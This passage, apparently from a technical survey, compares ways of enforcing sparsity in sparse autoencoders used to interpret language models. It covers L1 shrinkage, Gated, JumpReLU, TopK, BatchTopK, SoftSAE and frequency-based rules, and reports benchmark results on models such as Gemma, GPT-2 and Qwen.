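With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 when the true strength is 1. An activation of 1 would have a penalty of 0.2 and no error, while 0.9 has a penalty of 0.18 and an error of 0.01, for a total of 0.19. A true strength of 0.08 becomes zero. Every strength above 0.1 is reduced by 0.1, so weak occurrences shrink most in proportion. A strength of 10 shrinks by 1%, and a strength of 0.2 shrinks by half.

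Statisticians know this effect as "shrinkage" from the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. In a sparse autoencoder, shrinkage damages two of the three kinds of faithfulness. The latent misses weak occurrences of its concept, and the language model receives a weakened copy of the activation.

Wright and Sharkey looked for shrinkage in L1 autoencoders for all six layers of Pythia-70m, using 2,048 latents for each layer's 512-dimensional activations. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84–89% as long as the original activations. These figures somewhat overstate the shrinkage caused by the penalty, because an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than its target even without one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected for this by finding the single factor that would best rescale all the reconstructions. By this measure, the reconstructions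 from L1 autoencoders were still too small, and the bias grew with λ.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a cleaner test, which keeps the same latents active and refits only their strengths, on a toy model with about four active latents per input. Refitting raised the strengths in an L1 autoencoder by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of its squared error. In a TopK autoencoder, which has no penalty on strength, the average strength changed by only 0.05%.

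When Wright and Sharkey gave each latent an adjustable scale and retrained the decoder without the penalty, the latents that fired more often needed larger corrections (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of firing frequency). The formula for a single latent doesn't explain this, because it predicts that the loss of strength doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs. They hadn't expected the relationship and didn't find its cause.

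Their retraining also cut the squared error by 9% and closed 24% of the gap in perplexity. Adjusting the scales alone cut the error by 6% and closed 16% of the gap. Neither version changed which latents fired. When they also trained the encoder without the penalty, L0 rose sharply.

### Gated autoencoders

An encoder in the original design does two jobs with one number. Whether zⱼ is above zero determines whether latent j fires, and its size gives the strength. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into a gate gⱼ and a strength rⱼ for each latent:

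> zⱼ = rⱼ if gⱼ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate and the strength both come from comparing the activation with the same pattern, but each has its own scale and offset. This adds only two numbers per latent.

Training the gate takes some care because its output is a step from off to on, and a step has no useful gradient. The loss has three terms:

1. The squared error of the actual reconstruction, Dz + c.
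2. λ times the sum of the positive gate values.
3. The squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as if they were strengths.

The penalty pushes the gates down, and only the third term pushes them back up when a feature is present. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values can't influence the dictionary.

In the example with λ = 0.2, the second and third terms together are the old L1 loss, so a feature of strength 1 gets a gate value of about 0.9. The latent's activation can still be 1, because only the sign of the gate value matters. But a feature of strength 0.08 gets a gate value of zero, so its latent still doesn't fire. Gating corrects the strengths of the latents that fire but doesn't recover the weak occurrences that the penalty removes.

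Gated autoencoders estimated the strength of features with almost no bias, and at many places in the models tested they needed about half the L0 to recover the same share of the model's loss. To find out why, variants of the design were tested on GELU-1L, a single-layer language model. Each variant was trained at several values of λ, generally for 300,000 steps of 4,096 activations, and the variants were compared on their whole curves of loss recovered against L0.

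| Variant | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, with the third term also training the decoder | Whether to keep the penalty's influence out of the dictionary | Worse than Gated |
| Gated, without a separate scale for strengths | Whether an offset alone is enough | Slightly worse than Gated |
| Gated, with two fully separate encoders | Whether sharing patterns does harm | Slightly worse than Gated |
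| Finished L1 autoencoder with refitted scales and offsets | Whether shrinkage is the whole problem | Slightly better than L1, well short of Gated |

The last row matters most for faithfulness. Refitting removed the shrinkage but kept the encoder and decoder directions learned under the L1 penalty. Most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder remained, so the penalty had also led to worse directions.

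Another experiment tested the decoders alone by replacing the encoders with a stronger search algorithm, which picked latents and their strengths from each dictionary. Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. However, the best L1 dictionary, which came from a lightly penalised autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, roughly matched the best Gated one, which had an L0 of about 20. Much of the damage to the dictionary therefore seems to depend on the L1 penalty being heavy. These comparisons all measure reconstruction, not direction match. When people rated latents from both designs for interpretability, the Gated ones did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06).

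### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

Interference creates a problem for ReLU encoders even apart from the L1 penalty. In the pentagon of five features, an absent feature could give a false reading of 0.31. A ReLU latent can suppress that reading by subtracting 0.31 from everything, but it then reports a true strength of 1 as 0.69. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which has a threshold θ for each latent:

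> z = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the latent's reading before the activation function. Setting θ just above 0.31 removes the false reading and leaves the true strength of 1 unchanged. A Gated autoencoder with shared patterns is the same function, so the novelty was in the training, which replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty of λ for each active latent.

For a single latent whose correct activation is a, firing at a adds λ to the loss and not firing adds a². The latent should therefore fire when a is above √λ, and its activation should then equal a exactly.

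The difficulty is that the threshold gets no gradient on any individual input. A tiny change in θ almost never changes which latents fire. Averaged over all inputs, though, the loss changes smoothly, because some readings always lie near the threshold. The slope of the average loss is

> (R − λ) × p(θ)

where R is the average rise in squared error when the latent goes silent on an input whose reading is right at the threshold, and p(θ) is the density of readings there. If silencing the latent costs more than λ, training should lower the threshold. If it costs less, training should raise it.

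The method estimates this slope from a batch using only readings inside a narrow window around θ. If the window is too narrow, the estimate is noisy because few readings fall inside it, and if it is too wide, the estimate is biased. The implementation uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps the sharp step when computing the output but substitutes a gentler slope when computing gradients. In the original version, only the thresholds receive a gradient from the sparsity penalty, so the encoder and decoder directions learn from reconstruction error alone.

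In tests on Gemma 2 9B, each autoencoder had 131,072 latents. At the same L0, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Gated autoencoders in every comparison, and at least as well as TopK. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable.

### Penalties that level off

A third repair keeps the ReLU and bends the penalty. In February 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a penalty of the form

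> (A/B) tanh(Bz)

For activations near zero, this penalty rises with slope A, like an L1 penalty. For large activations it levels off at A/B, so shrinking a strong latent's activation barely reduces the penalty.

For a single latent with nothing overlapping it, the following settings give all three penalties the same cutoff of 0.1, below which a feature disappears: λ = 0.2 for L1, λ = 0.01 for the count, and A = 0.2 and B = 4 for tanh.

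| True strength | Reported with L1 | Reported with a count penalty | Reported with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tanh penalty fixes strong activations but helps weak ones very little. P-annealing instead replaces each z in the penalty with z to the power p and gradually lowers p from 1 during training, so the penalty starts as L1 and moves towards a count of nonzero activations. The finished autoencoder is an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) combines p-annealing with a separate correction for mismatched encoder and decoder directions.

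In Anthropic's experiment, tanh autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and could not get rid of them.

A year later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) returned to the idea, combining JumpReLU with a tanh penalty that includes decoder lengths. The sparsity penalty trains all the parameters instead of only the thresholds. A small extra term pushes a latent towards its threshold on every input where it is inactive.

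### What changes in the activation table

Refitting the strengths of a trained autoencoder changes the values in the active cells but not which cells are zero. The other repairs also change which cells are zero, because they alter which cells are worth activating. None of the repairs specifies how often any latent should be active. If all active cells have the same strength, the diagonal, always-on and crowded tables receive the same penalty under tanh, as they do under L1 and L0.

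One variant of the count penalty does distinguish between them. *Jumping Ahead* also proposes a quadratic version for reaching a chosen L0:

> λ(L0 on this input / target − 1)²

With a target of 1, the diagonal and always-on tables incur no penalty, while the crowded table incurs 12λ, with 9λ from the row with four active cells and λ from each empty row. The penalty acts like a soft form of TopK that evens out the rows but does not constrain the columns, so a single latent that fires on every input still incurs no penalty.

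In practice, the choice of penalty affects the columns. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents firing on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones. These made up fewer than 0.06% of all latents, or at most 78. But 78 latents each firing on 10% of tokens would already add about 8 to L0. The frequently firing latents also tended to be less interpretable.

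A plausible reason is that L1 penalizes a latent in proportion to its strength every time it fires, so a latent that fires strongly and often incurs a large total penalty. A count or tanh penalty penalizes a strong latent little more than a weak one. Gated autoencoders fit this explanation because their gates still carry an L1 penalty. Anthropic's results fit it less well. If only the penalty's size mattered, increasing the tanh penalty far enough should have removed the dense latents, but it didn't.

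Any reduction in frequent latents from L1 is also limited to the most frequent ones. At the lower threshold of 1% of tokens, Gated autoencoders had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more at higher L0. This is what the first prediction would suggest, since L1 discourages some dense latents but doesn't limit how often a latent may fire.

### Which penalties are still in use

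The plain L1 penalty is now used mainly in comparisons and in work that needs its particular properties. *D-Scope* (2026) trains L1, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders side by side on an image-generating model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses L1 because each latent's share of the total activation can then measure how much of the network's capacity its feature takes up. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites an evaluation on words with several senses, in which the older ReLU design remained competitive with JumpReLU and TopK. Gated autoencoders now appear mostly for comparison, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments.

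JumpReLU with an L0 penalty is common in large public releases. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used JumpReLU for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training combined a quadratic L0 penalty with a separate penalty on latents that fire on too many inputs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) chose JumpReLU as the main method for the Qwen3 models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a loss term of the same form as Anthropic's, which pushes silent latents to activate.

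Smaller projects have been slower to adopt JumpReLU. A 2025 post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, describes the original version as very hard to train, with L0 hardly responding to the penalty for the first billion tokens or so. It reports that Anthropic's recipe is much easier and, in toy models, tends to settle near the correct L0, though less consistently than plain L1. Most people training their own autoencoders at the time used BatchTopK, which let them choose the average L0 directly.

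## Top-k limits on each input or each batch

A top-k rule lets the researcher choose how many latents may be active, and training only has to minimize reconstruction error within that limit. With a penalty, the researcher instead sets the penalty's strength and measures L0 afterwards.

### The k-sparse autoencoder

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) proposed the top-k rule for small images of handwritten digits and toys. Many sparse autoencoders at the time had a target for each unit's average activity. Makhzani and Frey objected that such a target doesn't guarantee a sparse code for each input.

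Makhzani and Frey's method keeps the k largest readings (also called pre-activations) on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error, with no sparsity penalty. They used one set of weights for both encoder and decoder, but the rule works the same way when the two are separate.

A top-k limit with k = 2 turns readings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and −0.2 into 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. A ReLU would also keep the 0.6.

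Only the latents that survive this selection learn from the input. For a surviving latent j, the slope of the loss with respect to its reading is

> 2Dⱼ · (x̂ − x)

This slope is negative when the reconstruction contains too little of direction Dⱼ, so training raises the reading. The slope is zero for every other latent. The slope for the decoder direction is 2zⱼ(x̂ − x), which is also zero when the latent is inactive. In the example, the latent with a reading of 0.6 gets no update from this input, even if its direction would have fitted better than that of the latent at 0.7. It is updated only when it reaches the top two, either on another input or on this one after the competing latents have changed.

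When Makhzani and Frey trained on handwritten digits with k = 15, the units selected in the first few passes through the data kept being selected, and others never learned. They avoided this by starting at k = 100 and lowering k steadily over the first half of training.

They also proved a condition under which the k largest readings belong to the right latents. Suppose x is an exact sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, with strengths from z₁ (the largest) down to zₖ (the smallest), and the encoder compares x with those same directions. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute cosine) between any two directions in the dictionary. The selection is correct if

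> kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

For six equally strong features, the guarantee requires that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.083. If the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, the limit falls to 0.0083. In real dictionaries, the guarantee can hold only for small k. By the Welch bound, any 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.019, so the condition fails for every k above 25 even when the features are equally strong. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so top-k selection may still work at larger k, though one should expect mistakes on weak features.

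### TopK on language models

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to language models at OpenAI and called it TopK. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They added an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, but no sparsity penalty.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" compares TopK with three alternatives: ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, and ProLU, an early relative of JumpReLU. The main comparison uses layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and tries several learning rates and penalty strengths for each alternative. Because a penalty can't set L0 (the average number of active features per input) exactly, the paper interpolates between runs to compare the designs at an L0 of 128.

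| Measure | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at each L0 | 32,768 latents | TopK beat ReLU and ProLU and roughly matched Gated |
| Reconstruction error at each width | L0 of 128 | TopK gained more from extra latents than ReLU did |
| Next-token loss at each L0 | 131,072 latents | TopK was best |
| Next-token loss at each level of reconstruction error | L0 of 128 | TopK was best |

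The last row means that an error of a given size harmed the model's predictions less when it came from a TopK autoencoder. The team found the same on GPT-4, though they had less confidence in those runs.

TopK autoencoders do better partly because they avoid shrinkage. When Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and refitted only their strengths, ReLU activations rose on average and TopK activations did not. But refitting closed only part of the gap, so the L1 autoencoders also activated worse latents or had learned worse directions. The Gated experiments had suggested the same.

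Even with the best reconstruction, from the 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's next-token loss was only as good as that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder still scored 98.2% on loss recovered, which is measured against replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues also warned against treating reconstruction at a given L0 as the goal. An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but it would reveal no structure.

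These results date from 2024, and JumpReLU has since matched or beaten TopK on reconstruction, as in the Gemma 2 9B tests. TopK's advantage over a plain L1 penalty has held up better. In 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the comparison on a toy model with known features. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 well-represented features in every run, while L1 recovered 77% on average. But TopK recovered only 53% at k = 6 and 11% at k = 13, so its recovery rate depends heavily on choosing k well.

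TopK remains common in public releases. *Llama Scope* (2024) used it for Llama-3.1-8B. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used k = 50 for its autoencoders on Llama and Qwen models. It describes Qwen-Scope as another suite with fixed values of k.

### The cost of a fixed k

Suppose a batch contains two inputs. The first has 3 features, each of strength 3. The second has 12 features, nine of strength 3 and three of strength 1. The dictionary has one correct latent for each feature. Overlaps between directions give absent features false readings below 1.

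With k = 6, TopK must keep six latents on each input. On the first input, it keeps the three correct latents and the three largest false readings. On the second, it keeps six of the 12 correct latents and drops the other six. Of the 12 firings, 9 are correct (75% precision), and they cover 9 of the 15 features present (60% recall). Ignoring overlaps, the dropped features add 3 × 3² + 3 × 1² = 30 to the squared error.

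Changing k reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With k = 3, the first input is represented correctly but the second is missing nine features, while with k = 12 the second is correct but nine latents fire falsely on the first. The limit also affects what the dictionary learns in training. When k is too low, a latent that combines two features that often occur together reduces the reconstruction error more than a latent for either one. When k is too high, a latent can reduce the error a little by describing small details or noise. Gao and colleagues themselves called using exactly k latents per token "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to constrain the average number.

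A trained TopK autoencoder also depends on the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly and then became substantially worse. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studied a model that matches images with text, found that TopK reconstruction levelled off shortly above the training value, while ReLU autoencoders kept improving as more latents were allowed. One remedy is Multi-TopK, which adds an eighth of the reconstruction loss at 4k to the loss at k during training. This made the autoencoder usable over the whole range of k but slightly worsened reconstruction at the original k.

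### One budget for the whole batch

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the batch instead of to each input. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across the whole batch. Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice rule, developed at about the same time, makes the same selection.

In the two-input batch with k = 6, there are 12 places and exactly 12 features of strength 3, so BatchTopK keeps those:

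| Rule | Input with 3 features | Input with 12 features | Squared error from dropped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 6 | 3 correct, 3 false | 6 correct, 6 dropped | 30 |
| BatchTopK, k = 6 | 3 correct | 9 correct, 3 dropped | 3 |
| BatchTopK, k = 7.5 | 3 correct | 12 correct | 0 |

BatchTopK allocates its budget by the strength of the readings, not by the number of features in each input. If the first of two inputs had three features of strength 1 and the second had twelve of strength 3, BatchTopK with k = 6 would give all 12 places to the second. This allocation still reduces the total squared error the most, but it leaves the first input with no active features.

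A batch rule is awkward after training, because the code for one token would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed cutoff. They record the smallest reading that survives in each of a number of batches and average these values:

> θ = average over batches of (smallest surviving reading)

From then on, a latent fires whenever its reading is above θ. This makes the model a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all latents share one threshold, whereas ordinary JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. TopK also applies one threshold to all latents, but that threshold changes from input to input.

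The cutoff keeps the average L0 near k, but not exactly at k. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 320 had an average L0 of 302 on Gemma-2-2B, and those with k = 140 had an average of 153 on CLIP image embeddings. The CLIP autoencoders were trained on one set of images and tested on another, which may account for some of the difference from k.

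Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64 and a billion training tokens for each autoencoder. BatchTopK generally beat TopK on both reconstruction and next-token loss. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at every k but had a lower next-token loss only at k = 16. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites this mixed result as a reason not to rank such rules by reconstruction alone.

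The autoencoders used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. The tokens at the low end were all the marker that opens every text. Ayonrinde points out that this marker's activation is always the same, so one latent can describe it, whereas TopK would still use k. In Ayonrinde's tests on GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice also recovered more of the loss than TopK at equal sparsity. Neither comparison shows that the extra latents on a difficult token match features the model has there. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability but expected it to be similar to TopK's.

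*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets one exact limit on the total number of active features across all layers of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the computation of a model's layers. During training, the middle layers came to use a larger share of the active features, and reconstruction was better than with JumpReLU.

### Strong readings and important ones

All these rules assume that larger activations matter more. Ayonrinde calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and lists it as a limitation, since a weak activation may be critical in some contexts. JumpReLU makes a weaker version of this assumption, because it compares each latent's activation only with that latent's own threshold.

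Comparing activations across latents also requires decoder vectors of equal length. If one latent's encoder vector doubles in length and its decoder vector halves, its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same, but its activation doubles, so it can outrank latents that used to rank above it.

*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong latents crowd out steadier, weaker ones. If one latent fires with strength 10 on 2% of inputs and another with strength 1 on 30%, a cutoff of 2 keeps the first and zeroes every activation of the second. This is the right choice for reducing squared error, because each firing of the first latent removes about 100 times as much error. It is a mistake only if the weaker feature affects the model's output more than its strength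 suggests. High-variance directions can have little effect on a model's output, and presumably low-variance directions can have a large one.

Sampled-SAE, an alternative to BatchTopK, first scores each latent's column of activations across the batch, for example by the column's length. It keeps only the ℓ × k highest-scoring latents and applies BatchTopK to those. On one layer of Pythia-160M, the two length-based scores produced two to three times as many latents that fire on over 10% of tokens as BatchTopK did, and less absorption, but BatchTopK had better reconstruction.

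The rise in dense latents is largely a matter of arithmetic. If ℓ × k latents share a budget of k per input, each fires on an average of 1/ℓ of the inputs in that batch. At ℓ = 1, all of them fire on every input in the batch. To test the lottery argument directly, one could plant strong rare features and weak common ones in synthetic data and see which the autoencoders recover. Oozeer and colleagues built such data, but their Sampled-SAEs trained badly on it, so they had no recovery results.

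### Choosing k for each input

A batch budget lets the number of active latents vary as a by-product of the cutoff. Other designs predict the number directly.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had GPT-4.1 mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at the last token. For Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. The autoencoder converts the predicted score into a k between 20 and 320 and applies ordinary TopK with that value. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, it reconstructed activations better than seven other designs at the same sparsity. However, it was trained mainly on the last token of each text, so the results are weaker evidence about other tokens. A rating of a whole text is also a rather indirect estimate of how many features the model represents at one position.

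SoftSAE learns k from the reconstruction task itself. A small neural network reads the activation x and outputs

> k̂ = k_max × s(x)

where s(x) lies between 0 and 1 and k_max is twice the intended average. As with JumpReLU's thresholds, a hard selection gives no useful gradient for k̂. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂, and multiplies the latent's activation by its weight. A penalty rises smoothly as the average k̂ approaches and passes the target k, so the network can spend more on one input if it saves on others.

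Soft weights let the autoencoder encode information in latents whose weights are tiny but nonzero. A hard limit would remove these latents, so Stępień and colleagues freeze the network that predicts k̂ and switch to hard selection for the last part of training.

SoftSAE was tested on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. In the table, the absorption score measures how much absorption occurs (lower is better), and splitting is the number of latents that divide up a known feature (ideally 1).

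| Target k | Design | Variance explained | Absorption | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | TopK | 0.828 | 0.255 | 3.0 |
| 20 | BatchTopK | 0.831 | 0.317 | 2.9 |
| 20 | SoftSAE | 0.821 | 0.299 | 2.4 |
| 80 | TopK | 0.882 | 0.159 | 1.2 |
| 80 | BatchTopK | 0.882 | 0.116 | 1.0 |
| 80 | SoftSAE | 0.874 | 0.093 | 1.0 |
| 320 | TopK | 0.927 | 0.048 | 1.1 |
| 320 | BatchTopK | 0.928 | 0.072 | 1.3 |
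| 320 | SoftSAE | 0.920 | 0.029 | 1.3 |

SoftSAE reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK at all five values of k tested. At k = 320 its average L0 was the same as BatchTopK's, so fewer active latents don't explain the gap. It had less absorption than BatchTopK at every k, and less than TopK except at k = 20. But the differences between designs were mostly smaller than the effect of raising k. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, had much less absorption than SoftSAE at every k up to 160, and more at 320.

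On images, the predicted k̂ looked sensible. A picture of a single bird against a plain background got a low value, and pictures containing text or many objects got high ones. SoftSAE was slower to train than the other designs, taking about 6 hours on Gemma compared with 2.5. Stępień and colleagues expect the soft selection to become a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents.

### What the rules leave free

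| Rule | What is fixed in training | What is fixed in use |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Every row count, at k | Every row count, at k |
| BatchTopK and Mutual Choice | The batch total, at n × k | One cutoff, with an average near k |
| AdaptiveK | Each row count, from a complexity score | The same |
| SoftSAE | The average, softly, through a penalty | Each row count, from the predicted k̂ |

Each rule in the table constrains only the average L0, which is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, and doesn't set how often any individual latent fires.

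In practice, latents fire at widely varying frequencies. In TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents were always the same pair. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other on about 35%, more strongly near the beginning. It looked as if both would have fired even more often if other latents had not displaced them from the top k. At k = 512, with 768-dimensional model activations, the autoencoders learned many dense latents, somewhat like principal components, though every input still had exactly 512 active latents.

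## Targets for how often each latent fires

Column rules set or limit how often each latent fires and leave the number of active latents on each input free.

### A target for mean activity

An early column rule sets a target for each unit's mean activation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng described it in lecture notes on sparse autoencoders from 2011. For every unit, the loss includes a weighted penalty of

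> KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

where ρ is the target and ρ̂ is the unit's mean activation over the data. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability ρ and one that lands heads with probability ρ̂.

The penalty is zero when the mean equals the target, and it rises on both sides. For a target of 0.01:

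| Mean activation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.637 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.036 |

The penalty grows without limit as a latent's mean approaches 0 or 1. In the small tables of four inputs and four latents, the penalty at a target of 0.25 is zero for the diagonal and crowded tables. It is infinite for the always-on table, because one latent has a mean of 1 and the other three have a mean of 0.

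The formula suits sigmoid units because their outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their mean can be treated as a probability. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, and if its mean ρ̂ exceeds 1, then 1 − ρ̂ is negative and its logarithm is undefined. Makhzani and Frey (2014) raise this objection in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* and add that the penalty works only for certain targets and that a good weight for it is often very hard to find.

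ReLU units cause two further problems. A mean of 0.01 could come from a unit that fires at strength 1 on 1% of inputs or from one that fires at strength 0.01 on every input, so the target doesn't determine how often the unit fires. A ReLU unit that never fires also has a slope of zero, so even an infinite penalty can't revive it. A nearly silent sigmoid unit still has a small slope, and the penalty is steep enough there to push its activation steadily upwards.

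### Quotas within a batch

Makhzani and Frey replaced the target with a quota for each unit. Their k-sparse autoencoder, from the year before, kept the largest activations on each input. Their winner-take-all autoencoder instead keeps each unit's largest activations across a batch, for example the top 5%, and sets the rest to zero. With that setting, each unit keeps five activations in a batch of 100 inputs. Every unit therefore learns from every batch, but only from the inputs that produced those five activations.

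On handwritten digits, 1,000 units with a generous quota learned very local patterns, too primitive to be much use for classification. With a smaller quota, they learned longer pen strokes. When the quota was too small, the patterns became so global that they no longer broke a digit into parts. A frequency target therefore partly determines how local or global the learned features are, and a poor target can push them too far in either direction.

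A linear classifier using the winner-take-all units misclassified 1.20% of the digits, compared with 1.35% for the k-sparse autoencoder. The difference is small, and classification doesn't test whether features are faithful.

Feature Choice, the column rule that Ayonrinde proposed for language models, works nearly the same way. For each latent, it keeps the m largest readings in the batch. Suppose m = 2 and, in a batch of four inputs, a "dog" latent has readings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and a "heraldry" latent has readings of 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The rule drops the dog reading of 0.7, which is probably real, and keeps the heraldry reading of 0.1, which is probably interference.

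The uniform version of Feature Choice gives every latent the same m. The Zipf version ranks the latents by how often they fire and gives the latent at rank i a quota of

> mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

Ayonrinde fitted this curve to existing autoencoders for GPT-2 small, which gave α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8. The smallest autoencoders in the experiments had 3,072 latents, of which 0.8% were active on an average input, and the batches held 1,536 inputs. A uniform quota is therefore about 12 inputs per latent. The Zipf curve gives about 800 inputs to the most frequent latent, 58 to the latent at rank 100 and 2 to the least frequent.

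The Zipf version recovered over 10% more of the model's loss than the uniform version. Ayonrinde took this as further evidence that features are not equally common, but the training procedure could also explain the gap. Feature Choice fine-tuned dictionaries already trained with Mutual Choice, which lets frequencies vary freely. An auxiliary loss in the first stage also gave extra training to latents that fired much less than the Zipf curve predicted. A dictionary trained this way already has roughly Zipf-shaped frequencies, so uniform quotas would disrupt it badly whatever the true frequencies of the features are.

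In the same experiments, Zipf Feature Choice recovered more of the loss than TopK at equal sparsity, and it left no latents dead.

Batch quotas are awkward to use after training, for the same reason BatchTopK is. Makhzani and Frey turned off their quota after training and used the plain ReLU outputs, which are less sparse. A fixed cutoff for each latent would avoid the problem.

### Group Bias Adaptation

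Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each latent fires through its bias, the offset added to its reading. Lowering the bias makes the latent fire less often. Gradient descent trains all the parameters except the biases. The biases stay fixed after training, so the autoencoder can process one token at a time.

The method, called Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into ten equal groups. The first group has a target frequency of 10% and the last has a target of 0.1%, with each target about 0.6 times the one before. Every bias starts at zero, where a latent fires on roughly half of all inputs. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm checks how often each latent has fired recently:

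1. If the latent fired more often than its target, the algorithm lowers its bias by 1% of the latent's largest recent reading.
2. If it fired on fewer than one input in a million, the algorithm raises its bias by 1% of the average largest reading in its group.
3. Otherwise, the bias stays the same.

The third case covers a very wide range. In the first group, the algorithm leaves a latent unchanged whether it fires on 9% of inputs or 0.01%. The "targets" are therefore ceilings. The floor is so low that a latent falls below it only if it didn't fire at all during a check, since each check covers far fewer than a million tokens.

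Most latents seem to fire well below their ceilings. The autoencoders in the main experiments had about 66,000 latents. If each had fired exactly at its target, the average frequency would have been 2.5% and L0 about 1,640. But Chen and colleagues found that TopK with k = 300 had a similar reconstruction error, and the two methods reconstructed about equally well at equal L0, so the actual L0 was probably closer to 300.

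The algorithm also keeps every bias between −1 and 0. The lower limit prevents a runaway loop that Chen and colleagues saw in their experiments. Some latents fired often to offset a drift in the autoencoder's baseline. The algorithm kept lowering their biases, and gradient descent kept lengthening their weights in response. Inputs have length 1, so readings are usually well below 1 and a bias of −1 is already a strong restraint. A latent at the limit can still fire more often than its ceiling allows, and several fired on more than 10% of tokens. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the autoencoder represent a few extremely common features without a special group for them.

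With a ReLU, lowering a latent's bias also shrinks its output, so more latents have to fire to make up for the lost strength. Switching to JumpReLU, which avoids the shrinkage, made a marked difference to Group Bias Adaptation but almost none to TopK or L1.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the MLP outputs of layers 2, 13 and 26, using about 100 million tokens of code from GitHub or text from Wikipedia. At equal L0, the results were:

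| Compared with | Settings tried | Reconstruction by Group Bias Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Five penalty strengths | Much better |
| TopK | k from 50 to 600 | About the same |
| One group with a single target | Targets of 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.3% | Better in every experiment |

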